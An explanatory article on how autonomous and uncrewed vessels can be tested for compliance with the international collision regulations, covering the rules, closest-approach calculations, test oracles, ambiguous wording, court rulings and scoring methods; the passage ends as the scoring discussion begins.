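# Verifying that autonomous vessels comply with the international collision regulations

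## What do the collision regulations require of a vessel?

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (the COLREGs) sets the traffic rules of the sea. The rules govern how whoever is in charge of a ship must keep watch, how fast the ship may go, and which of two approaching vessels has to move aside and how. Navies and shipping companies now run vessels that software steers for some or all of a voyage, sometimes with nobody on board, and the same rules apply when these vessels meet ordinary traffic. To verify that such a vessel complies, its builders and regulators need evidence from simulation, sea trials and sometimes mathematical proof that it follows the rules when another ship approaches.

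### The treaty and the vessels it binds

States concluded the Convention in London in October 1972 under the body that is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It entered into force on 15 July 1977 and replaced regulations from 1960. The preamble of IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972) states the purpose as "to maintain a high level of safety at sea", and the first article commits each party to give effect to the rules. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee and another in its Assembly, and it still fails if more than a third of the parties object by a set date. IMO's *COLREG*, the agency's summary of the treaty, lists seven sets of amendments adopted between 1981 and 2013, which cover subjects such as traffic lanes, lights, distress signals and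 craft that skim just above the water, but not ships without crews.

The rules apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. A "vessel" is any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", whether or not anyone is aboard. The rules also cover naval craft. The American statute, reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, applies to "all vessels, public and private". Rule 1 lets governments give warships extra lights and signals, and lets them approve a near equivalent where a vessel of unusual construction cannot carry the standard lights or sound equipment, but it makes no such allowance for steering.

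Local authorities may also make special rules for harbours, rivers and lakes. On the Great Lakes, for example, American inland rules require a powered vessel crossing a river to keep clear of one going up or down it, whichever side the other vessel is on. Software that follows only the international crossing rule would act wrongly in about half of these encounters.

There are 41 rules in six parts, with four technical annexes on lights, sound equipment, fishing signals and distress signals.

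| Part | Rules | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | Application, responsibility, definitions |
| B | 4–19 | Steering and sailing |
| C | 20–31 | Lights and shapes |
| D | 32–37 | Sound and light signals |
| E | 38 | Exemptions for older ships |
| F | 39–41 | Verification of compliance |

Most of what a collision-avoidance system has to do comes from Part B of the regulations, which sets out duties in any visibility (Rules 4–10), duties between vessels in sight of one another (Rules 11–18), and duties in restricted visibility, such as fog (Rule 19). Part F, on verifying compliance, covers IMO's audits of governments, not the testing of ships. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), published by the US ocean and weather agency, gives the current wording of the rules.

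### Duties in any visibility

Rule 2 governs how to read all the others. A vessel that follows the other rules can still be at fault if it fails to take a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the particular situation calls for. Rule 2 also allows a vessel to depart from the rules when special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. A tester therefore cannot judge a vessel only by whether it followed the other rules, and it is hard to decide how to test against wording as open-ended as Rule 2's.

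Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", to make a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. Having a sensor switched on does not by itself meet this requirement.

Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the vessel can take effective action and stop within a distance that suits the conditions. It lists factors to consider rather than a limit in knots: visibility, traffic density, the ship's stopping distance and turning ability, background lights at night, wind, sea and current, and depth of water. A vessel with working radar must also consider the radar's limits, including the chance that it will miss small boats, ice and other floating objects at useful range.

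Rule 7 requires a vessel to use all appropriate means to find out whether there is a risk of collision, and to assume that there is if in doubt. The vessel must not draw conclusions from "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". The rule's one concrete test is that risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel (the direction in which it lies, in degrees clockwise from north) does not appreciably change. Risk may remain even when the bearing does change, particularly near a very large ship, near a tow, or at close range.

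Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision should be positive, taken in ample time, and large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar. A series of small alterations should be avoided because the other vessel may not notice them. Where there is room, a change of course alone may be the most effective action, provided it is early and substantial and does not lead to another close encounter. The vessel must slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to think. It must pass the other vessel at a safe distance and keep checking that its action is working until the other is "finally past and clear".

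Rules 9 and 10 add duties for narrow channels and for traffic separation schemes, which are marked one-way lanes for shipping. There are few figures on whether maritime traffic rules prevent collisions, but IMO cites a 1981 study that found 60 collisions in the Dover Strait between 1956 and 1960 and only 16 in a comparable period twenty years later, after lanes were introduced. Much else changed over those two decades, so the lanes may not account for the whole drop, though collisions rose sharply in areas without them.

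### Who gives way when vessels can see each other

Rules 11 to 18 apply only when one vessel is visible to the eye from the other; radar contact alone is not enough. The rules distinguish three types of encounter between two power-driven vessels at risk of collision. Port is a ship's left side, starboard is its right side, and the beam is the direction at right angles to its length.

- In overtaking (Rule 13), one vessel comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam. The overtaking vessel keeps clear. This rule overrides the rest of the steering rules, so even a sailing boat must keep clear of a motor ship that it overtakes.
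- In a head-on meeting (Rule 14), the vessels are on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.
- In a crossing (Rule 15), the vessel that has the other on its own starboard side keeps clear. If the circumstances allow, it must also avoid crossing ahead of the other.

The angles match the arcs of the lights that ships carry. Each sidelight, red to port and green to starboard, shines from right ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam, and the white sternlight covers the remaining 135 degrees. At night, a navigator who sees only another ship's sternlight is therefore overtaking it, and one who sees both sidelights is meeting it head-on.

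Two of these rules also cover unclear encounters. A vessel that is in doubt about whether it is overtaking, or whether it is meeting another vessel head-on, must assume that it is. Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel still counts as overtaking until it is past and clear, even if the bearing between the ships changes. A system that reclassified the encounter every second from positions alone could stop applying the duty to keep clear while that duty still held.

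When one vessel must keep out of another's way, the first is called the give-way vessel and the second the stand-on vessel. The give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action to keep well clear" (Rule 16). Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must at first hold its course and speed so that the other ship can predict its movements. It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the other ship is not doing enough to keep clear. If it does so in a crossing, it should not turn to port for a vessel on its own port side, since the other ship could turn to starboard late and collide with it. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel alone cannot prevent a collision, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help to avoid one. The give-way vessel still has a duty to keep clear throughout.

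Rule 18 ranks vessels by how freely they can manoeuvre. A power-driven vessel must keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, vessels whose work restricts their movement (such as dredgers and cable layers) and vessels "not under command", which are unable to manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances such as engine failure. Sailing and fishing vessels must keep clear of those less able to manoeuvre. Nearly all vessels should also avoid impeding a deep-draught ship that can barely leave its channel. Rule 18 has no separate category for ships without a crew, so an engine-driven autonomous vessel counts as a power-driven vessel. Having nobody aboard does not by itself make it "not under command".

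### Fog changes the duties

When vessels are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility, Rule 19 replaces the division into give-way and stand-on vessels. Each vessel that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. As far as possible, it should not turn to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, and should not turn towards a vessel abeam or behind the beam. Unless it has established that there is no risk of collision, a vessel that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, and stop altogether if necessary.

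Which collision rules apply depends partly on visibility. Two ships have different duties in fog than on a clear day, even if their tracks and radar pictures are the same in both cases.

### Measuring how close two ships will come

The rules set no numerical values for collision risk or safe distance. Navigators and engineers usually assess both using the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time until that moment (TCPA).

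Both follow from relative motion. Let **r** be the position of the other vessel minus that of one's own, and **v** the other vessel's velocity minus one's own. After a time t the separation is |**r** + **v**t|. Setting the derivative of its square to zero gives the moment at which it is smallest:

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed their closest point and are moving apart. If both have the same course and speed, **v** is zero, the distance never changes and TCPA is undefined. A CPA of zero with a positive TCPA means collision. This occurs exactly when **v** points straight back along **r**, so that the bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks, which is the bearing test of Rule 7 in vector form. The formulas treat ships as points moving in straight lines. This is a poor approximation for a 300-metre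 tanker at close range, which is one reason for the warning in Rule 7 about large ships.

### A crossing, worked through

In a simple case, two power-driven vessels meet on a clear day with plenty of sea room. The vessel under test, called own ship, steers north at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour; a nautical mile is 1,852 metres). The target ship is 3 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of own ship, steering west at 10 knots.

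With east and north as the axes, **r** = (3, 3) and **v** = (−10, 0) − (0, 10) = (−10, −10). Then **r**·**v** = −60 and |**v**|² = 200, so TCPA is 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, and CPA is zero. The ships start 4.24 miles apart, and the target stays on a bearing of 045 degrees until they collide. It is on own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way. At night, the target's red port light would be visible from own ship. The target has own ship on its port side, so it must at first hold its course and speed.

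Own ship's margin depends on when it turns, how far, and in which direction. The figures below assume that it turns instantly and without losing speed. A real ship takes time to turn, so its margins would be somewhat smaller.

| Own ship's action | Distance apart at the turn (miles) | CPA (miles) | Where own ship crosses the target's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course | – | 0 | Collision |
| Turns 60° to starboard (course 060) after 6 minutes | 2.83 | 1.41 | Astern of the target |
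| Makes the same turn after 15 minutes | 0.71 | 0.35 | Astern of the target |
| Turns only 10° to starboard (course 010) after 6 minutes | 2.83 | 0.25 | Astern of the target |
| Turns 60° to port (course 300) after 6 minutes | 2.83 | 1.41 | Ahead of the target |

Because the ships have equal speeds and began on a collision course, CPA = d × sin(θ/2), where d is the distance between them when own ship turns and θ is the angle of the turn. Rule 16 requires early and substantial action; turning earlier increases d, and turning further increases θ. Waiting from the sixth minute to the fifteenth reduces the CPA by three quarters and leaves the target to judge, three minutes from collision, whether the other ship will act at all. A 10-degree turn at the sixth minute gives an even smaller CPA than a large turn at the fifteenth, and the target might well not notice it.

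The last row matters most for testing. A turn to port gives exactly the same CPA as the proper turn to starboard, but it breaches Rule 15 because it takes own ship across the target's bow, about a mile and a half ahead of it, when a turn to starboard was possible. CPA measures only how close the ships came, so it cannot show whether the manoeuvre was the one the rules require.

In clear weather, the target is correct to hold its course. If the ships followed the same tracks in fog and could detect each other only by radar, the target too would have to take avoiding action in good time.

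### Automation, remote control and autonomy

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code for cargo ships in effect since 1 July 2026, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can, "to a varying degree", operate independently of human interaction. Remote operation means that someone runs functions of the ship from outside it. A process is autonomous if it is designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Added automation makes a ship a MASS only if the technology is autonomous or remotely operated and augments or replaces something that the crew on board would otherwise do.

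In the crossing above, an officer on the bridge might decide to turn and set the autopilot to 060, which is automation. Someone in a control room ashore might watch the radar picture and order the turn over a data link, which is remote control. Or software might track the target and choose the turn itself, which is autonomy even if a crew is aboard to watch it. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) has nobody on board, but that alone does not show which of these it uses.

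An earlier IMO exercise sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists these as decision support with a crew on board, remote control with a crew on board, remote control without one, and full autonomy. The Code instead treats each function separately, so voyage planning, situational awareness, collision avoidance and route execution may each be autonomous or remote, and the arrangement may change during a voyage. This suits testing better, because calling a ship "degree three" does not specify who or what decides to turn. Whatever the arrangement, the Code calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship and has the means to intervene. The Code does not apply to warships, but the COLREGs do, so a naval USV can fall outside the Code and still have every duty described above.

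### What a test has to cover

The Code distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is testing and evaluation to prove that the ship and its systems meet the technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation, including abnormal and adverse conditions. If a developer's requirement is "keep a CPA of at least one mile", the turn to port in the table passes verification by a wide margin. Validation should reveal the problem, because a ship that habitually crosses ahead of traffic it should pass behind is unsafe even if it meets its specification.

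Either kind of testing has to follow a sequence of four steps: detect the other vessel, classify the encounter, decide what to do, and manoeuvre. This sequence closely matches the Code's definition of a control action, which covers acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and implementing the decision.

Detection includes estimating the target's position and velocity, and small errors matter. If the tracker in the example estimated the target's course as 280 degrees instead of 270, the computed CPA at the start would be 0.37 miles instead of zero. The bearing would seem to drift, and a system with an alarm threshold below 0.37 miles would continue on its course.

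Once the system has tracked another vessel, it must classify the encounter to determine its own vessel's duty. If a vessel approaches another from 20 degrees behind the starboard beam, the encounter is a crossing and the approaching vessel stands on. At 25 degrees, it is overtaking and must give way. An error of a few degrees can reverse the obligation, so Rule 13's instruction to assume overtaking when in doubt is very important for software. The system must also recognise what kind of vessel it has met, since a cargo ship must give way to a trawler with its nets out whichever side the trawler is on, and determine whether the two vessels are in sight of each other.

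The decision must satisfy several rules at once. In the example, own ship must keep well clear, make a change the target can see, avoid crossing ahead, and avoid hitting a third vessel. Researchers often test a narrower set of requirements. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search by computer for encounters in which a learned controller breaks the rules. Their specification covers only encounters between two power-driven vessels on the open sea in which the vessel under test must give way. Passing this test would not show that a controller follows the rules on standing on, fog, fishing boats or safe speed.

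The rudder and engine must carry out the planned turn in the actual wind and sea. The system must keep monitoring the target until it is past and clear, and take further action if the first is not working. If the ships still pass too close, the distance alone does not show which step failed. A late turn to 060 looks the same from another ship whether the radar detected the target late, the software misclassified the encounter as overtaking, or the rudder was slow. Test engineers therefore need records from inside the system at each step, as well as the two ships' tracks.

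## Which parts of the rules resist being turned into a test, and should they be rewritten?

Records from inside the system can show which step of an encounter went wrong, but only after someone has decided that the vessel did something wrong. Engineers call the procedure for deciding this a test oracle. It takes the recorded behaviour and returns a pass or a fail. For some rules an oracle is easy to write because the test is geometric, such as whether one vessel lies more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam. But most of the duties in Part B depend on words such as "early", "substantial" and "safe", which the treaty does not define in miles, minutes or degrees.

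### Words without numbers

In his 2019 paper *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe examines the steering rules from the standpoint of a programmer who has to code them. He concludes that the number of miles or minutes meant by "early" or "as soon as it becomes apparent" depends on the circumstances. Two ships alone on the ocean can easily turn to keep well apart, but in the Singapore Strait the same turn may put a ship in front of a third.

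In *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) drafted amendments, including some with numerical values, to rules that cause difficulty for autonomous ships. They asked 223 licensed deck officers whether the existing text or the amendment would better preserve safety, or whether both would do so equally.

| Wording | What a tester has to fix | What the amendment said | Officers who preferred the existing rule |
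|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision (Rule 7) | When the duties begin | CPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 91% |
| "Early" action (Rule 16) | The latest acceptable moment | Act at 2 miles in open water, 1 mile in restricted water | 83% |
| "Readily apparent" change (Rule 8) | The smallest acceptable turn | 15 degrees | 93% |
| "Safe distance" (Rule 8) | The smallest acceptable CPA | 0.5 miles | 88% |
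| "As soon as it becomes apparent" (Rule 17) | When the stand-on vessel acts | CPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 83% |
| "Immediate danger" (Rule 2) | When a vessel may depart from the rules | CPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 80% |
| "Safe speed" (Rule 6) | The highest acceptable speed | Predetermined limits for each location | 67% |
| "Good seamanship" (Rule 8) | A standard of competence | "Not making a nautical error" | 85% |

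Each figure looks reasonable alone, but a ship can meet the proposed figures for "early" and "readily apparent" and still pass closer than the proposed safe distance. In the earlier crossing, where two ships at 10 knots met at right angles, a turn of θ degrees at distance d gave a CPA of d × sin(θ/2). A ship that turned 15 degrees at two miles would therefore pass only 0.26 miles from the other, about half the proposed safe distance. It would have to turn 29 degrees to reach half a mile. In restricted water, where it could wait until one mile, it would have to turn 60 degrees.

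If the six-minute figure marks the start of a risk of collision, the risk in this crossing begins when the ships are 1.4 miles apart, by which time the give-way vessel should already have acted. At the same moment, the stand-on vessel would have to manoeuvre and both ships would be allowed to depart from the rules, whereas the existing text separates these stages in time.

Even the two-mile figure has changed meaning. Porathe quotes advice from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, to aim for a CPA of two miles in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters. Hannaford and colleagues, citing the Institute's guideline through an earlier paper by Porathe, used the same numbers as the distances at which to act. To pass two miles clear with a 60-degree turn, own ship in the crossing must turn at four miles, 17 minutes before the ships would otherwise collide. At two miles,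 it has eight and a half minutes left.

A test for "ample time" in Rules 8 and 19 also needs a starting point. If a vessel's radar picks up a target late and the software then turns at once, the response is immediate when measured from detection, but it may be far too slow when measured from the moment a proper look-out would have found the target. Measuring from that earlier moment fits the rules better, since Rules 5 and 7 already require a vessel to use all appropriate means of detection, but the tester must then specify what a proper look-out would have seen.

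Whether a turn is "substantial" depends partly on who is watching. In a collision appeal, nautical assessors, who are experienced mariners advising the court, told the UK Supreme Court that unprocessed radar may not reveal another ship's turn unless the turn significantly alters the relative motion (Briggs and Hamblen, *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)*, 2021). A tester applying Rule 8 as written would therefore model the other ship's view and ask whether an officer there could have noticed the manoeuvre in time to rely on it.

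For "safe speed", a natural requirement is that the vessel can stop within the distance it can see. Porathe points out that ordinary ships do not always meet it, since in many parts of the world they regularly sail in fog so thick that the bridge crew cannot see their own bow. An autonomous ship could not meet this requirement and also keep pace with such traffic. "Restricted visibility" has no threshold either. Fog often lies in banks, so a vessel in clear air may have to apply the fog rule to a target hidden in the fog.

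### Seamanship and the permission to depart from the rules

Rule 2 cannot be reduced to a distance or speed, because it refers to "the ordinary practice of seamen" and permits departures from the other rules in immediate danger. Porathe reads it as an instruction to always follow the rules and to break them when necessary, so a navigator who has an accident has probably violated one part or the other.

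In the Supreme Court's judgment, Briggs and Hamblen read the permission to depart from the rules more narrowly. They hold that compliance is itself the first principle of good seamanship, so nobody can set a rule aside by appealing to seamanship in general. A departure must meet a "stern test of necessity". They also cite a standard textbook, under which a departure requires clear proof that keeping to the rules would have caused the danger.

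That proof is easier to get in a simulator than in a courtroom, because the tester can replay the encounter with own ship obeying the rule and see whether a collision follows. The result depends on how the simulated target behaves. Almost any departure by own ship will look necessary if the target always holds its course to the end, and almost none will if it always swerves at the last minute. The tester therefore has to decide how the target will behave before looking at what own ship did.

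"Ordinary practice" assumes that seafarers mostly agree. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues in Vessel Manoeuvring* reports a survey of about thirty ships' officers, pilots, lawyers and officials about a large ship in a narrow channel that must either hit a small craft or run aground. The second and third mates were nearly unanimous for running aground. Masters of oil and chemical tankers answered that a fully loaded crude carrier would, in the extreme, ram the smaller vessel, because grounding could spill its cargo. Two masters of bulk and container ships would also refuse to ground, and would slow down to limit the damage. Four of the five chief mates did not reply. The sample is tiny and the dilemma is rare, but there seems to be no settled practice in such cases for a developer to copy or an oracle to enforce.

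### When three ships meet

The overtaking, head-on and crossing rules each divide duties between two vessels. When a third vessel is present, those duties can contradict one another. Suppose three power-driven ships, in clear weather, are each three miles from the same point and steering towards it at 10 knots, on courses 120 degrees apart. Each pair starts 5.2 miles apart, and the bearings between them stay constant.

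| Ship | Course | On its starboard bow (must give way to) | On its port bow (must stand on for) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | B | C |
| B | 240 | C | A |
| C | 120 | A | B |

If all three hold their courses, they collide after 18 minutes. An oracle that checks one pair at a time will fail ship A whatever it does. A breaches its duty to keep clear of B if it holds on, and its duty to keep course and speed for C if it turns or slows. The same is true of B and C. The ships can still pass safely if each turns 60 degrees to starboard after six minutes. They then circulate as if on a roundabout, and no two come closer than three miles.

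English case law suggests a way to resolve apparent conflicts between the stand-on duty and another rule. Briggs and Hamblen would relax the stand-on duty enough to allow compliance with the other rule, and leave the duty to keep clear in full force. They rely on older decisions under which a vessel's "course" is the one it needs for its evident purpose. As a judge put it in 1928, "You keep your speed although you stop to pick up a pilot". That purpose can include avoiding a third vessel, so ship A may turn to avoid ship B and still be standing on for ship C.

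Briggs and Hamblen add that the purpose must be reasonably apparent to the give-way vessel. C has to be able to see why A is turning, which means C must have noticed B. A fair test would therefore record what each ship could detect, as well as where it went. Like any formal version of Rule 17, it would also have to allow for a stand-on vessel lawfully slowing for a pilot or following a bend in a channel.

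The three ships had plenty of room, but Verma, Varghese and colleagues work through a case without it in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, a 2025 proposal. An autonomous cargo ship must give way to a tanker on its starboard side. Shoal water rules out a large turn to starboard, and a turn to port would bring it towards a fishing vessel, to which it must also give way. Their system slows the ship substantially and adjusts its course slightly to starboard, so that the tanker crosses ahead. This seems sensible, but an oracle that checked only for a bold turn would fail it. Real traffic can involve more than three ships. Porathe uses a snapshot of shipping off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, to show how giving way to one vessel can create a conflict with the next.

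### How courts settle the meaning afterwards

Where the text leaves a question open, the answer may come only after a collision. On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates when it struck the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting just outside the dredged channel for a local pilot to guide it in. The sky was clear, and the ships had been visible to each other for 23 minutes on a bearing that did not appreciably change. The tanker had the container ship on its starboard side, so it had to keep clear if the crossing rules applied.

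The High Court in 2017 and the Court of Appeal in 2018 held that the crossing rules did not apply. Rule 9 requires a vessel following a narrow channel to keep to the starboard side, and the judges thought that adding crossing duties would cause confusion when one ship was leaving the channel and another was preparing to enter. They also held that the tanker was not on a definite course, because it was moving at one or two knots and its direction of travel varied between 081 and 127 degrees.

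In 2021 the UK Supreme Court reversed both rulings. A steady bearing is enough for the crossing rules to apply, even if a ship's course is unsteady. Almost any vessel can take a bearing with a compass, but changes in another ship's heading can be hard to see. According to the court's summary of *Evergreen Marine* (2021), the crossing rules can be set aside near the channel entrance only when there is a compelling necessity. They still bind a ship waiting to enter. They stop applying between an approaching ship and one leaving the channel only when the approaching ship is on its final approach and shaping its course for the starboard side of the entrance.

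Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, thinks the Supreme Court was right on both points because it started from the text and its safety purpose, while the lower courts relied on remarks in earlier cases. But Jackson finds the Supreme Court's handling of the main precedent, from 1949, unconvincing. The case went back to the High Court for a new division of blame, in *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*. The trial judge noted that he and the Court of Appeal had thought good seamanship governed the tanker, whereas the Supreme Court applied the crossing rule. He raised the tanker's share of liability from 20 to 30 per cent, seven years after the collision.

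An oracle written from the 2018 judgment would have excused the tanker from giving way, but one written from the 2021 judgment would not. Under the newer reading, software on the outbound vessel also has to infer the other ship's intentions, because a ship that is waiting can have much the same position and speed as one beginning its final approach. A program that discarded targets without a steady course would have missed the *Alexandra 1*.

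Courts also divide fault between vessels, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. The *Ever Smart* was on the wrong side of the channel, going too fast, and keeping such a poor look-out that its master asked "what's that?" just before the impact. The tanker's master had misunderstood a radio conversation and failed to turn towards the channel. Whether a test ends in a collision or a safe passage therefore does not establish whether the vessel under test was at fault.

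The case law is still developing. Verma and colleagues cite a 2025 judgment on the ships *Kiveli* and *Afina I* as confirming that the head-on rule takes priority over the crossing rule. Briggs and Hamblen say that courts should read the rules uniformly across countries, but foreign judges need not follow English decisions. A developer who builds case law into a vessel therefore has to choose which courts' decisions to use and update the vessel as new ones are issued.

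### Local customs that depart from the text

Some crews follow neither the text of the rules nor the courts. An officer of the *Stena Carisma*, a ferry that crossed between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at more than 30 knots, told Porathe that it kept out of the way of "everything that moves" because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. Porathe reports a similar habit among the ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør. This evidence comes from conversations with mariners, not measurements. An autonomous ship that must give way to such a ferry may begin its turn just as the ferry, which should be holding its course, turns as well. A tester who uses only targets that follow the rules would never see this.

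Customary behaviour can also fall short of the rules. The crews of most small coastal craft, according to He, either do not understand the rules or ignore them, and fishing boats are prone to stop, speed up and turn abruptly. A sound test needs some target vessels that are more courteous than the rules require and some that ignore their duties, and its designer must specify how own ship should respond to each.

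### Whether to change the rules

One argument for putting numbers in the treaty is that builders and testers would work from the same ones, and an officer who met an autonomous ship would know when it was going to act. Porathe accepts that this would greatly help developers but opposes it because the text would have to be very long, would still miss cases, and would become outdated as ships and training change. For example, a rule to act six minutes before a collision would apply at 0.7 miles for two ships crossing at right angles at 5 knots each, but at four miles for two ships meeting head-on at 20 knots each.

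The officers in the survey mostly agreed with him, but the percentages should be treated with caution. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and fewer than half of the 562 participants completed the questionnaire. Each officer also judged only one draft of each amendment, and the draft of Rule 17 turned a permission to act into an obligation. Many officers, however, commented that they would object to any figure, since half a mile from a sailing boat is very different from half a mile from a loaded supertanker. One proposal that Hannaford and colleagues found in the literature would require only autonomous ships to stay a set distance from others when moving at a set speed. Human crews would have no new rule to learn, but a distance suited to the waters off Skagen would still be wrong for the mid-Atlantic.

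Porathe would keep the treaty general, so that courts can interpret it, and make the algorithm precise. Developers could study recordings from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), by which ships broadcast their position, course and speed, to work out what counts as "early" in a particular stretch of water. Such local figures suit approval for a defined area better than a worldwide number would. But if the treaty gives no figures, the developer chooses the ones its own software is judged by, and two companies could choose different distances for the same strait. Software that learns from AIS recordings would also pick up local habits that breach the rules, and the recordings leave out many small craft. Requiring developers to publish their figures, and the approving authority to accept them before testing began, would answer much of this objection. Porathe also warns that software that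 foresees a conflict hours ahead may make a manoeuvre that confuses the officer on a nearby ship, so it should behave in ways that people expect.

Guidance is quicker to issue than a treaty amendment, and its publisher can revise it after each new judgment. It also fits the IMO's 2021 review of its treaties, which favoured keeping as much of the present text as possible. In the United States, the Navy told the Navigation Safety Advisory Council about uncrewed vessels as early as 2008, according to the chronology in U.S. Coast Guard Proceedings. The council's Resolution 16-01 concerned best practices for these vessels, and the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Unmanned Maritime Systems (UMS)* contrasts the council's caution with Rolls-Royce's plans for autonomous ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* gives its officers tools for judging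 risk but does not change owners' duty to follow the navigation rules.

The most useful guidance would probably say which rule prevails when rules conflict. Verma and colleagues propose considering immediate danger first, then vessels with special status, then visibility, then channels and traffic lanes, and finally the type of encounter. Their system logs the rules behind each manoeuvre so that an investigator can see how it was chosen.

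However, no court has to accept such a ranking of the rules, and it can misstate the law. Verma and colleagues cite the *Ever Smart* case for ranking a ship constrained by its draught above the crossing rule, but the Supreme Court's summary contains nothing about draught. Other vessels must avoid impeding such a ship, but Rule 8 still requires the ship to follow the steering rules once there is a risk of collision. In one of their worked examples, a deep-draught autonomous ship holds its course as a ferry crosses from starboard. The ferry should not have crossed, but a ship that relied on this ranking could hold its course when it should take avoiding action.

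A more cautious proposal, from He, is that the IMO should not apply the rules directly to autonomous ships until it has fully considered their safety. In the meantime, pilots would guide the ships over longer distances near ports. But other crews would no longer know who had to give way. The Supreme Court rejected a similar gap in the rules in *Ever Smart*, because two crossing ships are safer when both know which must keep clear than when each takes some unspecified seamanlike action.

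A distinct light has more support among mariners. Porathe suggests a purple light on the mast, visible all round, and an "A" beside the ship's symbol on electronic charts, because software may judge matters such as visibility differently from a person. Of the officers surveyed, 72 per cent favoured a light in a new colour, the largest majority for any amendment. Hannaford and colleagues notice a tension, since many of the same officers said that autonomous ships should count as ordinary vessels, in which case nobody needs to tell them apart. A crew that sees a fishing vessel's lights knows it must keep clear, whereas the purple light would change nobody's duty. Some crews might still give the ship extra room when they ought to hold their course, and others might cut across its bow because they trusted it to yield. A simulator trial of how officers steer would be better evidence than a survey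 of what they prefer.

Ships could also tell each other where they mean to go. Porathe recalls a case in the English Channel in which a ferry turned to port to run down the outside of the traffic lanes. The pilot of a bulk carrier assumed that the ferry would cross ahead and made several small turns to starboard to give way. The ships collided and the ferry sank. If the ferry had broadcast its next few waypoints, the pilot would have seen its plan. Eleven bridge officers, pilots, harbour masters and traffic controllers tried such a system in a simulator of the Humber estuary in 2014. Their feedback was positive overall, but the test was small and measured opinion, not safety. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) also links transparency in autonomous ships to standardised exchange of routes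 and intentions.

Sharing intentions can fail, as it did in *Ever Smart*, where the tanker's AIS was not working and its master erred because he believed a radio message told him what the other ship would do. Briggs and Hamblen insist that the rules must work for every vessel, including a small boat with only a compass. Exchanged routes therefore cannot replace the rules, but they could help with the three-ship case. A stand-on vessel may turn for a third ship if its reason is apparent to the give-way vessel, and a broadcast route could make that reason apparent without amending the treaty.

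## How can a vessel's compliance in an encounter be scored?

Because the treaty gives no figures, test engineers supply their own and compute a score from the ships' recorded tracks. The crudest score is a count of collisions. Woerner (2014), in *COLREGS-Compliant Autonomous Collision Avoidance Using Multi-Objective Optimization with Interval Programming*, compared steering a fleet of small uncrewed craft by the COLREGs with steering it by a generic avoidance method. The fleet that used the rules had significantly fewer collisions and was almost as efficient. Five craft ran on the water together, the largest such test that Woerner knew of. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, have since run eight. But a collision count gives the same score to a ship that gave way early and one that narrowly avoided a collision.

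In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) described a finer scheme, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as part of a proposed "road test" for autonomous vessels. Each vessel gets two scores from 0 to 100 per cent, one for safety and one for compliance with the rule that applied. The researchers had noticed that many papers called an algorithm compliant without saying which rules it followed or how well. One such algorithm never turned to port in a head-on meeting, but did not seem to favour turns large enough for the other ship to notice.

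### From tracks to roles

The evaluator needs only a log of each vessel's position over time. Woerner and colleagues assume the positions are nearly perfect, which is reasonable on an instrumented test range. Heistand and Payne (2025), who developed a different formula with US Navy funding, say in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* that AIS broadcasts may be too imprecise or too infrequent for an accurate score.

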